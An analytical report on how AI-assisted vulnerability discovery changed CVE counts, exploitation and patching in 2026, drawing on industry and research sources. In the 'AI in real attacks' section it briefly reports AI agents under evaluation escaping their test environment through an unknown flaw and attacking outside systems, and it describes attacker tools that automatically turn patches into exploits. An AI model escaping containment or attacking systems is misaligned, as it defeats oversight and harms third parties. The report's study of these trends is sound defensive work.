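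Many flaws never get a record, including many of the thousands of bugs OSS-Fuzz found. By mid-2026 Anthropic had announced about 23,000 findings, but Garrity (2026) could trace only 126 records to them in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, largely because most of the findings were still waiting for review. A software maker can also cover several similar bugs with one record, and two issuers sometimes publish separate records for the same flaw.

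The count can also rise without anyone finding more flaws. Around 2024, three companies that specialise in WordPress, a program for building websites, began issuing many more records for its plugins. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, issued more records in the first half of 2026 so that defenders could look the flaws up. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* points out that the monthly count had already begun to climb faster in October 2022, before AI agents were finding flaws.

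Measured growth differs between catalogues, even for the same six months. Garrity found that the number of CVE records rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous half-year. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, based on the company's own catalogue, gives a rise of 8%. Counts for a single update can also differ. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) compares 622 flaws in Microsoft's July update with 206 in June's, a threefold increase. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) gives 571 for June, of which 208 were Microsoft's own, making July's count only 9% higher.

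### How much the count rose

Lbath and colleagues used the public CVE list as of 31 October 2026, which held about 304,000 records published since 2018. Issuers published 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

Forecasters expected far fewer records. FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted in a mid-year update that the whole year would bring roughly 66,000 (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that CISA had counted more than 67,000 by September, when experts projected 96,000 for the year. Two more months at October's pace would bring the total to about 124,000.

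Most of the acceleration came after March. In the first three months of 2026, submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database were only a third higher than a year earlier. Reports to maintainers rose sooner, and a privately reported flaw can easily take three months to become public. On GitHub, these reports quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily. The number of people reporting more than doubled, and none of them sent more than about 3% of the reports, so a few prolific users can't explain the increase.

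### Who published the extra records

GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft account for two-thirds of the rise. Some of them publish in large batches. Oracle patched a record 1,449 flaws in its July update, according to Carrier Management (2026). But the number of records also grew at about two-thirds of the largest issuers and for every type of vulnerability, which a policy change at one or two issuers wouldn't produce.

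Records that vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after never growing more than 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and reward programmes, rose only 1.6-fold, although they had been growing faster than the vendors' since 2022. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most so far from AI discovery of vulnerabilities.

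That inference is weaker than it looks, because the maker often publishes the record even when an outsider found the flaw. Mozilla found most of Firefox's new bugs itself, but outsiders sent curl many of its reports. A maker normally publishes a record when it releases the fix, so the 2.8-fold rise is better evidence about repair than about who found the flaws. If makers had already been fixing flaws as fast as they could, they couldn't have published nearly three times as many records without more capacity.

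This supports claim (a), that discovery had limited how many flaws became known, and it covers far more software than Firefox and Chrome. However, software makers may have started issuing records for bugs they used to fix quietly, and some records describe flaws that nobody has fixed.

### More severe flaws

Lbath and colleagues counted a record as severe if it was rated high or critical (at least 7 out of 10) on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The share of severe records was 46% in 2025 and 56% in July through October 2026. If unscored records were severe at the same rate as scored ones, issuers published about 1,800 severe records a month in 2025 and about 9,500 in October 2026.

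The share was already rising before AI agents found many flaws. With the mix of issuers held constant, it rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, then to 57% in the later months of 2026. The last increase was nearly three times as large as each of the earlier ones.

Changes in scoring could explain part of the rise in the share of flaws rated severe. Lbath and colleagues used the issuer's score if there was one, otherwise CISA's, and otherwise the one from NIST's National Vulnerability Database. According to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, NIST stopped scoring most new records in 2026 and concentrated on flaws that attackers have used and on software important to the government. If less serious flaws now go unscored more often, severe flaws make up a larger share of the scored records. Issuers may also be giving higher scores. Models tend to rate flaws as more serious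 than maintainers do, so an issuer who accepts a model's rating will often publish a higher score.

Records that credit an AI system were about as likely to describe severe flaws as other records from the same issuers. Either AI doesn't find worse flaws than people do, or many of the other records also came from AI.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) seems to point the other way. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on the target from a distance, compared with 26% of the others. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives Google's own risk ratings for the two groups:

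| Google's rating | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

The two analyses are compatible because Google compared AI-found flaws with all others, while Lbath and colleagues compared them with flaws in records from the same issuers. Google thinks much of the difference comes from researchers pointing their agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning everything. Flaws in such software tend to be serious regardless of who finds them.

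The remainder in the table should be the high-risk flaws, and it is about 3% in both groups. Google reserves that rating for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and on a wide scale without overcoming a major obstacle. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reported 131 of them in January and 350 in August. A company that patches everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more has thousands of flaws to consider each month, but only a few hundred of those published get Google's top rating.

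### Older flaws and newer finders

Public records of severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues measured a flaw's age from the release that introduced it to its fix. They could do this for most Linux kernel records but for only 2% to 3% of other records, and these mainly covered Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases.

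Most of the increase in old flaws followed the general rise in records, but their share of flaws with a known age also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The surge could come from new mistakes or from the discovery of old ones, and the age of the flaws helps to separate the two. Programmers now write much of their code with AI, and some of the new records surely describe mistakes in that code. But ten-year-old code predates AI coding agents, so people had previously missed its flaws.

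Many of the people finding flaws are also new. About 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and these credit 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Finders with no earlier credit since 2018 received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025.

The number of finders rose 2.6 times and the number of records naming a finder rose 2.1 times, so the average number of records per finder fell by about a fifth. The growth therefore came from more people taking part, as would be expected if skill was scarce, as Ptacek argues, and AI then supplied it. The figures probably overstate the number of newcomers, because an experienced researcher who starts using a company name or a new pseudonym counts as a new finder.

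### How much of the rise is due to AI

Few records include the tool the finder used, and counts of AI's share differ widely. Garrity combined his own list of Anthropic's disclosures with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) gives a much smaller count for the security company Securin.

| Source | Period in 2026 | Flaws credited to AI | Share of all records |
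|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | January to October | 2,290 | 2.6% |
| Garrity | January to June | 1,061 | About 3% |
| Verma | Up to late July | 186 | 0.5% |

(The shares are calculated from each source's figures.)

Lbath and colleagues counted a record as AI-credited if an AI system or its operator appeared in the record's credits or in a list from a lab or vendor. By that measure, AI-credited records rose by about 2,000, which is 4% of the total increase of 50,000. This is a minimum, because most records don't name a finder and a person who finds a flaw with an AI agent can give only their own name.

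Ordinary growth explains only a modest part of the rest. If all records had grown by a factor of 1.3, the highest annual growth in vendors' records from 2019 to 2025, there would have been about 51,500 by October, 38,000 fewer than there were. New issuing policies explain some of those 38,000, but they wouldn't bring in thousands of new finders or uncover so many old flaws in the Linux kernel.

Discovery by AI is therefore the most likely main cause. Most of the acceleration followed the release of much better models in the spring, and Chrome's developers and Microsoft have described their own use of AI to search for vulnerabilities. No one has shown what fraction of the increase is due to AI, and Lbath and colleagues don't attempt an estimate.

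### Repair times hardly changed

Vendors were publishing far more fixes, but flaws took about as long to fix as before. The Zero Day Initiative's median fix time for 2026 was still within its range since 2016, 96 to 119 days. None of the advisories that Lbath and colleagues sampled credits an AI system. The same engineers had to handle both these reports and AI-found flaws, so a shortage of engineers should have delayed these fixes.

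The most recent quarter may show a first sign of that, with a median of 148 days, the highest in the series. The figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes, so it could easily be due to chance.

The steady median could also hide a slowdown. It includes only flaws that vendors fixed, so a report that has been open for a year doesn't affect it. Growth in reporting can also hide a slowdown. Suppose a vendor fixes half of its reports in 30 days and the other half in 150, an average of 90. If the number of reports doubles, the number of quick fixes doubles within a month, but the slow fixes released at that point still come from the smaller, earlier group. Two-thirds of the fixes are then quick, and the average falls to 70 days although the vendor isn't working any faster. If reports to the Zero Day Initiative grew in 2026, delays may have grown even though the median didn't change.

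Chrome's median time to fix bugs reported by outsiders was 44 days in 2025 and also changed little in 2026. Its developers fixed bugs from AI-credited reports faster, but those reports may have come with better tests or described simpler bugs. Lbath and colleagues didn't compare bugs of equal difficulty.

So easier discovery has increased the number of fixes but has not shortened users' wait for each one. That wait may have become more dangerous if others are now more likely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

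### Whether the surge will pass

Some people in security expect the number of new flaws to fall once AI has searched existing code. Lbath and colleagues trace this forecast to posts by the security specialists Heather Adkins and Jason Clinton and to the 2026 summit of Linux maintainers. Clinton warned that things would "get a lot worse before they get better". Writing for WeLiveSecurity, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET argues that thirty years of old software is a finite amount and that developers will search new code before they release it, though he adds that this optimism may be misplaced. Others, including the security engineer Alex Gaynor and Stenberg of curl, doubt that fixing bugs one by one will ever eliminate them all.

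The forecast assumes that flaws are sparse, in Schneier's sense, but an experiment at Arizona State University suggests that they aren't yet sparse in the Linux kernel. Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students searched the kernel with older GPT models and found about 300 flaws. The total rose to about 600 after they gave the models better workflows, and to about 1,000 after they trained them on the properties of known vulnerabilities. Mythos had reportedly found 479. Each improvement in method turned up hundreds more flaws in code that others had just searched, as new ways of fuzzing USB code had done. The team was soon finding flaws faster than it could write them up with proposed fixes.

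If searching were substantially reducing the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, old flaws should eventually become a smaller share of those recorded. Counts should also fall in the projects that searched hardest and earliest, such as Firefox, while they were still rising elsewhere. The severe share might fall too, if people find and report the worst flaws first. But as of October, the overall monthly count was still rising, and the shares of old flaws and severe flaws were both growing.

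But the early part of a successful clean-up would look the same, since searchers have to find the old flaws before they can run out of them. Records also lag behind discovery. In November, Anthropic's backlog of unreported candidates was nearly as large as two months of records from all issuers at October's pace. Many of those candidates will never get a record, but enough could to keep the count high for some time after discovery slowed.

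Duplicates would be a more direct test. Suppose two teams search a program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, each team has found about half of what there is to find, so the total is about 200. If only five are the same, the total is about 2,000. In general the estimate is

(flaws found by team 1 × flaws found by team 2) ÷ flaws found by both.

Teams that use similar models will find more of the same vulnerabilities than independent teams would, which makes the total pool of vulnerabilities look smaller than it is. The CVE catalogue can't show how often teams find the same vulnerability, because maintainers normally merge duplicate reports before anyone publishes a record. PHP's security team and GitHub could publish those numbers.

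Records crediting AI grew at a rate of 8.8 times a year between July 2025 and September 2026. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario in which this growth slows and the number of records peaks at about the time the optimists expect. They assume the number then halves every 10 to 24 months, based on what happened after earlier waves of fuzzing and code audits. Even at that rate, it would take between 20 months and four years to fall to a quarter of the peak.

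The count would also fall if many projects began to ignore low-severity flaws, as Stenberg has considered doing, even though those flaws would remain in the code. To tell whether software was running out of flaws, researchers would also need to know how much searching had found nothing, which hardly anyone publishes.

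## Evidence from attacks and from organisations that install patches

The best evidence on which flaws attackers used and how many machines got the fixes comes from companies that investigate break-ins and companies that scan their customers' machines for missing patches. Public records show how many flaws became known, but cover neither question.

### How intrusions begin

Verizon, the US telecoms company, publishes a yearly report on data breaches, which are incidents confirmed to have exposed data to someone unauthorised. The 2026 edition analysed more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), before the large AI searches of 2026. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a similar report by Mandiant,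 based on more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations in 2025.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives Verizon's figures for both years. Pesoli and colleagues quote Mandiant's previous report, and Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* gives Mandiant's latest figure for stolen credentials, such as passwords.

| Report | Began with an exploited flaw | Began with stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2025 edition | 20% | 22% |
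| Verizon, 2026 edition | 31% | 13% |
| Mandiant, 2025 edition | 33% | 16% |
| Mandiant, 2026 edition | 32% | 9% |

Exploited flaws were the most common way in among Mandiant's 2025 cases, but about two-thirds of the intrusions began in some other way. Email phishing, in which a message tricks somebody into handing over a password or running a program, began 6% of cases, down from 14% in the previous report. Phone calls with the same purpose began 11%. Verizon's 2025 report put phishing at 16%.

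The share that Verizon attributes to exploited flaws rose by half in a year, while Mandiant's hardly changed. Verizon combines data from many contributors, so a change in who contributes can change the result. The rise could also be real but concentrated in organisations that don't hire Mandiant. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon suggested that AI might already be helping attackers, but its researchers attributed more of the rise to organisations falling behind on patches. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

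Another 10% of Mandiant's cases began with a "prior compromise", in which one group breaks in and hands its access to another. Among ransomware cases the share was 30%, double that of the year before. Some of those first break-ins probably used software flaws too, so 32% may understate their share. The median time between the first break-in and the second group's arrival fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. Criminals sped up this part of an attack without finding any new flaws.

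In Mandiant's cloud cases, by contrast, exploits began only 6% of intrusions, compared with 23% for voice phishing and 16% for stolen credentials, SecurityWeek reported. A likely reason is that the cloud provider installs most of the patches, which leaves customers' staff and passwords as easier targets. If so, faster patching reduces exploits, but attackers switch to other methods, so break-ins fall by less than exploits do.

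### How often the flaw was unknown

An "exploited flaw" in these reports can be a zero-day or a flaw that the victim could have patched a year earlier. Attackers had to find or buy only the zero-days.

The security company VulnCheck knew of 884 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025. Attackers exploited nearly a third of them on or before the day they became public, according to an article reposted on longform.social. That is about 290 flaws, while Google counted 90 zero-days in use that year, 48% of them in products for businesses. VulnCheck's number includes flaws first attacked on the day of disclosure, some of which attackers may have learned about from the announcement. The two companies may also monitor different software.

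If every exploited flaw led to the same number of breaches, roughly 10% of the breaches in Verizon's data began with a zero-day by VulnCheck's count, and roughly 3% by Google's. The assumption is certainly wrong, since spies may use a zero-day against a handful of targets while a criminal group uses one against hundreds. But even if the true share were 20%, twice the higher estimate, attackers could have carried out the other 80% of breaches without discovering a flaw. Claim (c), that discovery limited what attackers could do, is therefore probably false for most of the attackers in Verizon's data.

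Attackers also ignored nearly all the flaws that other people discovered. VulnCheck's chief technology officer, Jacob Baines, said that barely 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025 were exploited. At that year's rate of publication, 1% is a little under 500 flaws, so several hundred of the 884 must have become public in earlier years. These figures include only exploitation that somebody noticed, but even if the true number were ten times higher, about nine in ten flaws would have gone unused.

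Greig reports that Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by two-thirds, though the number of CVE records more than doubled. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed the increase in exploitation to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws rather than to a large number of new zero-days.

One of these flaws was in software from BeyondTrust, which companies use to control access to their systems. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found it without human help. Within four days of its disclosure in February, Google saw one group exploiting it, and five more were doing so by the seventh day. The groups stole data and installed malicious software, including cryptocurrency miners. Rescorla used Q for this kind of damage, which follows when a defender's discovery becomes public before users have installed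 the fix. Whether reporting the flaw was still worthwhile depends on whether attackers would have found it anyway, which nobody knows.

### Why espionage is undercounted

Breach statistics are much less informative about espionage, where zero-days are probably most useful. Spies try to stay hidden as long as possible, whereas ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid. In Mandiant's investigations, attackers went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases.

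Spies often break into routers and the devices that let staff connect from home. These devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. They also have little storage, which makes it hard for investigators to examine them afterwards. Attackers using the BRICKSTORM malware, which runs in a device's memory, have kept their access for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, so the record of how the attacker got in may be gone long before anyone looks for it.

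This affects the percentages as well as the totals, because Mandiant's shares cover only investigations that identified the way in, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes. Suppose that Mandiant investigates 80 break-ins by criminals, who used an exploit 30% of the time, and 20 by spies, who used one 80% of the time. Exploits began 40 of the 100. If investigators can identify the way in for 70 of the criminal cases but only five of the spies' cases, they will probably count about 25 exploits in 75 cases, or 33%. (These numbers are invented.)

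Google's count of 90 zero-days has the same weakness, since it leaves out zero-days that nobody detected. So claim (c) could be true for the espionage groups that need to get into well-patched organisations, even if it is false for most criminals.

### Whether attacks have become faster

Two statistics on how quickly attackers use a flaw seem to conflict. Mandiant's mean time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that the attack came on average a week before the patch. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing in CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited flaws. The median stayed between 2 and 5 days each year from 2022 to 2026.

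Differences in dates probably explain part of the disagreement. Mandiant's mean had already dropped to 5 days by 2023, the second year of the KEV series, so some of its fall probably came before that series began. From 2023 to 2025 the mean fell by only another 12 days. If attackers had first exploited 4% of the flaws 300 days before the patch, instead of on the day it came out, that alone would lower the mean by 12 days.

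The rest comes from what the two statistics count. Lbath and colleagues included only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the flaw's record. They also measured time from the record, while Mandiant measures it from the patch. An invented example with five flaws in each of two years shows how much this can matter. In the example, each flaw's patch and record come out on the same day, and CISA lists the flaw on the day of the first attack or, if attackers were already using it, on the day of the record.

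| Year | Days from patch to first attack | Mean | Median | Median on the KEV measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | −5, 1, 3, 20, 296 | 63 | 3 | 2 |
| Later | −60, −2, 3, 9, 15 | −7 | 3 | 3 |

The mean falls by 70 days, but the median stays the same and the KEV measure rises by a day. The flaw that attackers first used after 296 days greatly raises the earlier mean, and the KEV measure excludes it. The flaw they used for 60 days before the patch lowers the later mean, but it counts as zero on the KEV measure.

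A few very early attacks can make a mean negative, so the −7 days doesn't establish Kutscher's interpretation that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists. The share of flaws attacked on or before the day they became public is better evidence. VulnCheck reported that this share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to nearly a third in 2025, yet Lbath and colleagues cite VulnCheck as finding it flat. They could both be right if they compare different periods and the share rose in 2025, then levelled off. CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's entries in the KEV catalogue on or before the date of the flaw's record, with no trend.

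Public exploit code didn't appear sooner either. In 2026 it came a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 or 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

These figures are too early to show the effect of the newest models. The KEV series covers records published up to mid-July 2026, and GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that built the Firefox exploits, came out in August. The large fall in Mandiant's mean came before AI agents were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused it.

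For a company deciding how fast to patch, the dispute matters less than it seems. A company that takes a month to install a patch will still be unpatched when the typical first attack comes, whether that is a week before the patch is released or a few days after. But the first attack anywhere in the world seldom hits that company. Each extra day without the patch gives more attackers time to reach it, so cutting the delay from 40 days to 20 would still prevent some break-ins.

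### AI in real attacks

By late 2026 attackers had started to do what Anthropic and Epoch AI had tested in the laboratory. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a tool called exploit_agent that Google found on a server its operator had left exposed. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) explains that the tool continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, using several language models, some running on the attacker's own machines. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it automatically. Two months earlier, Google had said that it hadn't seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind against real targets.

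The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the tool had successfully attacked. The stolen data doesn't prove that the new exploits worked, because the operator could have gained access using the password-guessing scripts on the same server.

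Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models to study patched flaws than to search for zero-days, because a patch limits how much material the model has to examine. If that is right, AI mainly helps these attackers build exploits for flaws that defenders have already found.

Attackers targeted PaperCut's print-management software both before and after its flaws became public. The first attacks, in late August, combined two zero-days to break into PaperCut servers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and the monitoring company GreyNoise believes that those attackers also used language models to write their exploits. In one case they gained control of the victim's whole network within minutes. Only the first attacks required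 discovering new flaws, since the later attackers could work from the announcement and target organisations that hadn't yet installed the patch.

In May 2026 Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented that by finding the exploit first.

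Other tools automate parts of an intrusion that don't involve finding a flaw. Google saw an attacker use one called CAIRN while breaking into an organisation in the US aerospace sector. Another attacker scanned organisations across Asia with a system based on PentAGI, an openly available tool for testing networks. Lbath and colleagues cite a September report by Gambit Security on AI agents that were breaking into hundreds of online retailers for about $25 each. At that price, an attacker can afford to target small shops that would have earned them too little to justify a skilled person's time, the same kind of neglected target that worried Ptacek. For now, agents that act without restrictions leave many traces, which makes them easier for defenders to detect.

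In July 2026 one such attack came from AI agents rather than criminals. The agents, which OpenAI was evaluating, used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. Investigators often learn which tools an attacker used only when the attacker makes a mistake, such as leaving a server open, so the known cases are a minimum and are more likely to involve careless attackers. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said attackers are mostly going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

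### How slowly organisations install patches

If attackers mostly use flaws that already have a patch, the obvious candidate for the bottleneck is deployment. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. (Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls this a mean, but Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, from a company that supplied some of the data, calls it a median.)

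The median organisation also had about 50% more of these flaws to deal with than a year earlier. If it had 100 flaws the first year and 150 the next, fixing 38% and then 26% of them would mean fixing 38 the first year and 39 the next. So the number fixed hardly changed.

One would expect this if organisations were already fixing as many flaws as they could. By the doubling test, it is some of the best evidence that discovery was not limiting security for the typical organisation in this sample, at least for flaws under attack. The calculation is rough because it applies shares for all organisations to the median organisation's workload. Security Point Break reports that organisations did more patching overall in 2025, so some of the extra work may have gone into flaws outside the catalogue.

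"Fully fixed" is also a strict standard. If it means that no vulnerable machine is left, a company that has patched 99 machines out of 100 has not fully fixed the flaw. It is much safer than before, although an attacker may need only the last machine. Tenable sells software for managing vulnerabilities, and organisations that buy such software probably patch faster than others, so the average organisation may do worse than these figures suggest.

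The low share is surprising because CISA's KEV catalogue already lists, for free, flaws that attackers have used. Without such a list, a company might reasonably patch the wrong flaws first, since barely 1% of new ones are ever exploited. Better rankings of flaws would therefore help less than one might hope. Verizon's explanation is that organisations often have more flaws than they have time to patch (Insurance Journal, *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough*, 2026).

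### What takes the time

The hospital with the picparse scanner first has to find out that the scanner is affected. The scanner's manual probably doesn't mention picparse, and the hospital's IT department may not manage the machine. The manufacturer controls the software, the radiology department controls the schedule and the IT department controls the network. OpenAI had a similar problem even with its own services.

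Once the hospital has the manufacturer's patch, it needs to test it and find a time to install it. Suppose that testing takes 14 days and the scanner can be out of use on one evening a month. A patch that has passed its tests then waits another 15 days on average, so the whole process takes about 29 days. If an AI agent cut the testing to one day, the total would fall to 16 days. Faster testing couldn't reduce it much further, because most of the remaining delay comes from the schedule. A second scanner would help more, since the hospital could update one while patients used the other. (These numbers are invented too.)

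Old equipment may never get a patch, because the manufacturer may have gone out of business or stopped supporting that model, just as older versions of PHP are no longer supported. Finding more flaws in such a machine does not fix it. A hospital that has one can only replace it, keep it away from attackers or accept the risk.

These delays in deployment have different remedies, so no single investment could shorten them all. Automatic updates deal with most of them on phones and browsers, where the maker controls the software and a restart takes a minute. They help much less with machines that have to keep running.

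### Deadlines and the cost of hurrying

Governments can order organisations to patch faster. CISA's three-day deadline for US federal agencies is far shorter than the 43 days taken by the median organisation in Verizon's data. But it applies only to flaws in the KEV catalogue, which attackers have already used before the three days begin. The deadline can limit how many agencies become victims but comes too late for the first victim, which is presumably why the order also requires a search for earlier break-ins.

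A shorter deadline also leaves less time for testing. The Associated Press reported that outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) between 11 and 17 November 2026. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage. Only the NSA's outage is therefore evidence about patching, and that evidence rests on one official's statement.

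Still, a well-run company might wait to install a patch because it could break something. Suppose one untested patch in 100 stops an important system. Attackers exploit barely one flaw in 100 anywhere, and rarely use it against any particular company. If a company installed every patch immediately, the resulting outages would probably outnumber the break-ins it prevented. But when attackers are already using a flaw against similar companies, waiting is usually the greater risk. Companies face this choice more often as AI finds more flaws, because each additional fix is another patch to test. As models get faster at turning patches into exploits, companies will also have less time to see whether attackers are using a flaw before they decide.

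## Evidence on defences that depend less on fixing bugs one by one

An organisation that installs every patch the day it comes out is still open to unreported flaws. Some defences work against those flaws too, by ruling out a whole kind of mistake, putting flawed code out of attackers' reach, or limiting what an attacker gains by exploiting it.

### Gaynor's case for fixing causes

Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argued for such defences in July 2026 in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*. The "vulnpocalypse" is the flood of newly found flaws. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a program contains, so people plan as if they will keep turning up at the same rate as before. Then a new technique, such as fuzzing or AI, finds far more than teams can fix alongside their other work. Some teams fall so far behind that they are in effect fixing flaws at random and hoping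 attackers miss the rest. Others keep up by dropping all their other projects, which only gets them back to where they were.

Gaynor's alternative relies on many flaws having the same cause. Gaynor once helped a team with an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines of code. Every database command in it was open to SQL injection because programmers had pasted visitors' text straight into the commands. The team wrote one function that handled such text safely and switched every command to it, often by search and replace, rather than reviewing the commands one by one. This removed thousands of flaws in a week or two, and an automatic check kept them from coming back by rejecting any new code that bypassed the function. At the five hours per fix that picparse needs, 3,000 separate repairs would have taken one person more than seven years.

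Gaynor argues that a team overwhelmed by reports should still make time for a big redesign by accepting somewhat slower fixes for individual flaws, and should make the change in small steps that are each useful. This is harder for a tiny project. If a safer way of reserving memory took 56 hours to introduce, the picparse volunteers would fix nothing else for two months, and meanwhile attackers could exploit the flaws already reported.

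By Gaynor's count, this kind of fix could address six of the ten most common causes of flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, including the top three, so the approach could help against real attacks. But the web application was an easy case, because one team owned all the code and could change most of it mechanically.

Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. Defenders could do this by finding and fixing flaws until few old ones remain, while checking new code before release. Firefox's 423 security fixes in one month show how fast a well-staffed team can fix flaws. Searching also finds one-off mistakes that no general rule would have prevented.

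Others at Anthropic are closer to Gaynor's view. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that fixing individual flaws scales poorly because even a critical fix "tells you nothing about the vulnerabilities that remain". That is a little too strong, since people often find related flaws by studying a fix, but a fix does nothing about unrelated ones.

The earlier worked example shows how the two approaches work in combination. If both sides find all 1,000 flaws and defenders repair 90% of them, defenders make 900 repairs and attackers can still exploit 100 flaws. If 600 of the flaws share a few causes and defenders remove those causes first, they need only 360 individual repairs to fix 90% of the remaining 400, and attackers can exploit 40.

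### Languages that rule out memory errors

Picparse can write past the end of the memory it reserved because languages like C don't prevent it. If it were written in a memory-safe language such as Rust, it would stop instead. An attacker could still crash picparse with a malicious image but couldn't use this flaw to take it over.

Memory errors made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025, after Google began writing new code in memory-safe languages. If the number of other vulnerabilities stayed the same, the number of memory errors fell by more than 90%, and it fell by more than 80% even if other vulnerabilities doubled.

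Google got this result without rewriting all of Android. At the repair rate Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, just under a quarter of the old memory errors would remain six years after programmers stopped adding new ones.

Those leftovers are a problem now that AI agents are good at finding old flaws. Rewriting the code that contains them is slow, partly because other programs may rely on its undocumented behaviour. According to Lbath and colleagues, language models have translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C to safe Rust. The scanner manufacturer would also have to replace its four-year-old copy of picparse with the new version. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent SQL injection.

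Hardware can catch some memory errors in old code without a rewrite. With memory tagging, the processor labels each block of memory and checks that the program is using the right label. If picparse writes into a neighbouring block with a different label, the processor stops it. Provos notes that Google's Pixel phones already have this feature and that Apple has announced its own version. He credits the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi with observing that people may replace their hardware sooner than programmers can rewrite the world's C and C++. That is plausible for phones but much less so for hospital scanners.

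### Removing code that attackers can reach

A program's attack surface is the part of it that an attacker can reach. Defenders can shrink it without knowing what the flaws are through kernel tailoring, which means building an operating system kernel with only the features a particular machine uses. In a 2013 study that Lbath and colleagues cite, tailoring removed 50% to 85% of the attack surface. If flaws were spread evenly through the code, an attacker with ten usable flaws would be left with five at most, and perhaps only one or two.

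Rohlf used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects and reported 493 issues (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*). Eleven of the projects meant to reserve some functions for logged-in users, but all 11 had mistakenly left some code reachable without a login. None of these mistakes was immediately exploitable on its own.

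Claude also found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without any warning, and 94 of them turned off a security control. In four projects, administrators could block a computer by name, but the block stopped working if they had also turned off name lookups, because the server then compared the name with a numerical address and the two never matched. In another case, a 21-year-old conflict between two settings let anyone connect to a server that was supposed to require a certificate.

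Work on OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, shows that reducing the code attackers can reach is promising but difficult. The program processed a key before checking whether it allowed that type of key. Anyone could therefore reach about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code before logging in, even if the administrator had excluded the algorithm that code implemented. OpenSSH 10.5 moved the check to the start, but Claude then found two remaining gaps, one of which let a client misstate the type of key. Lbath and colleagues report that the project as a whole removed a fifth of the code reachable before login.

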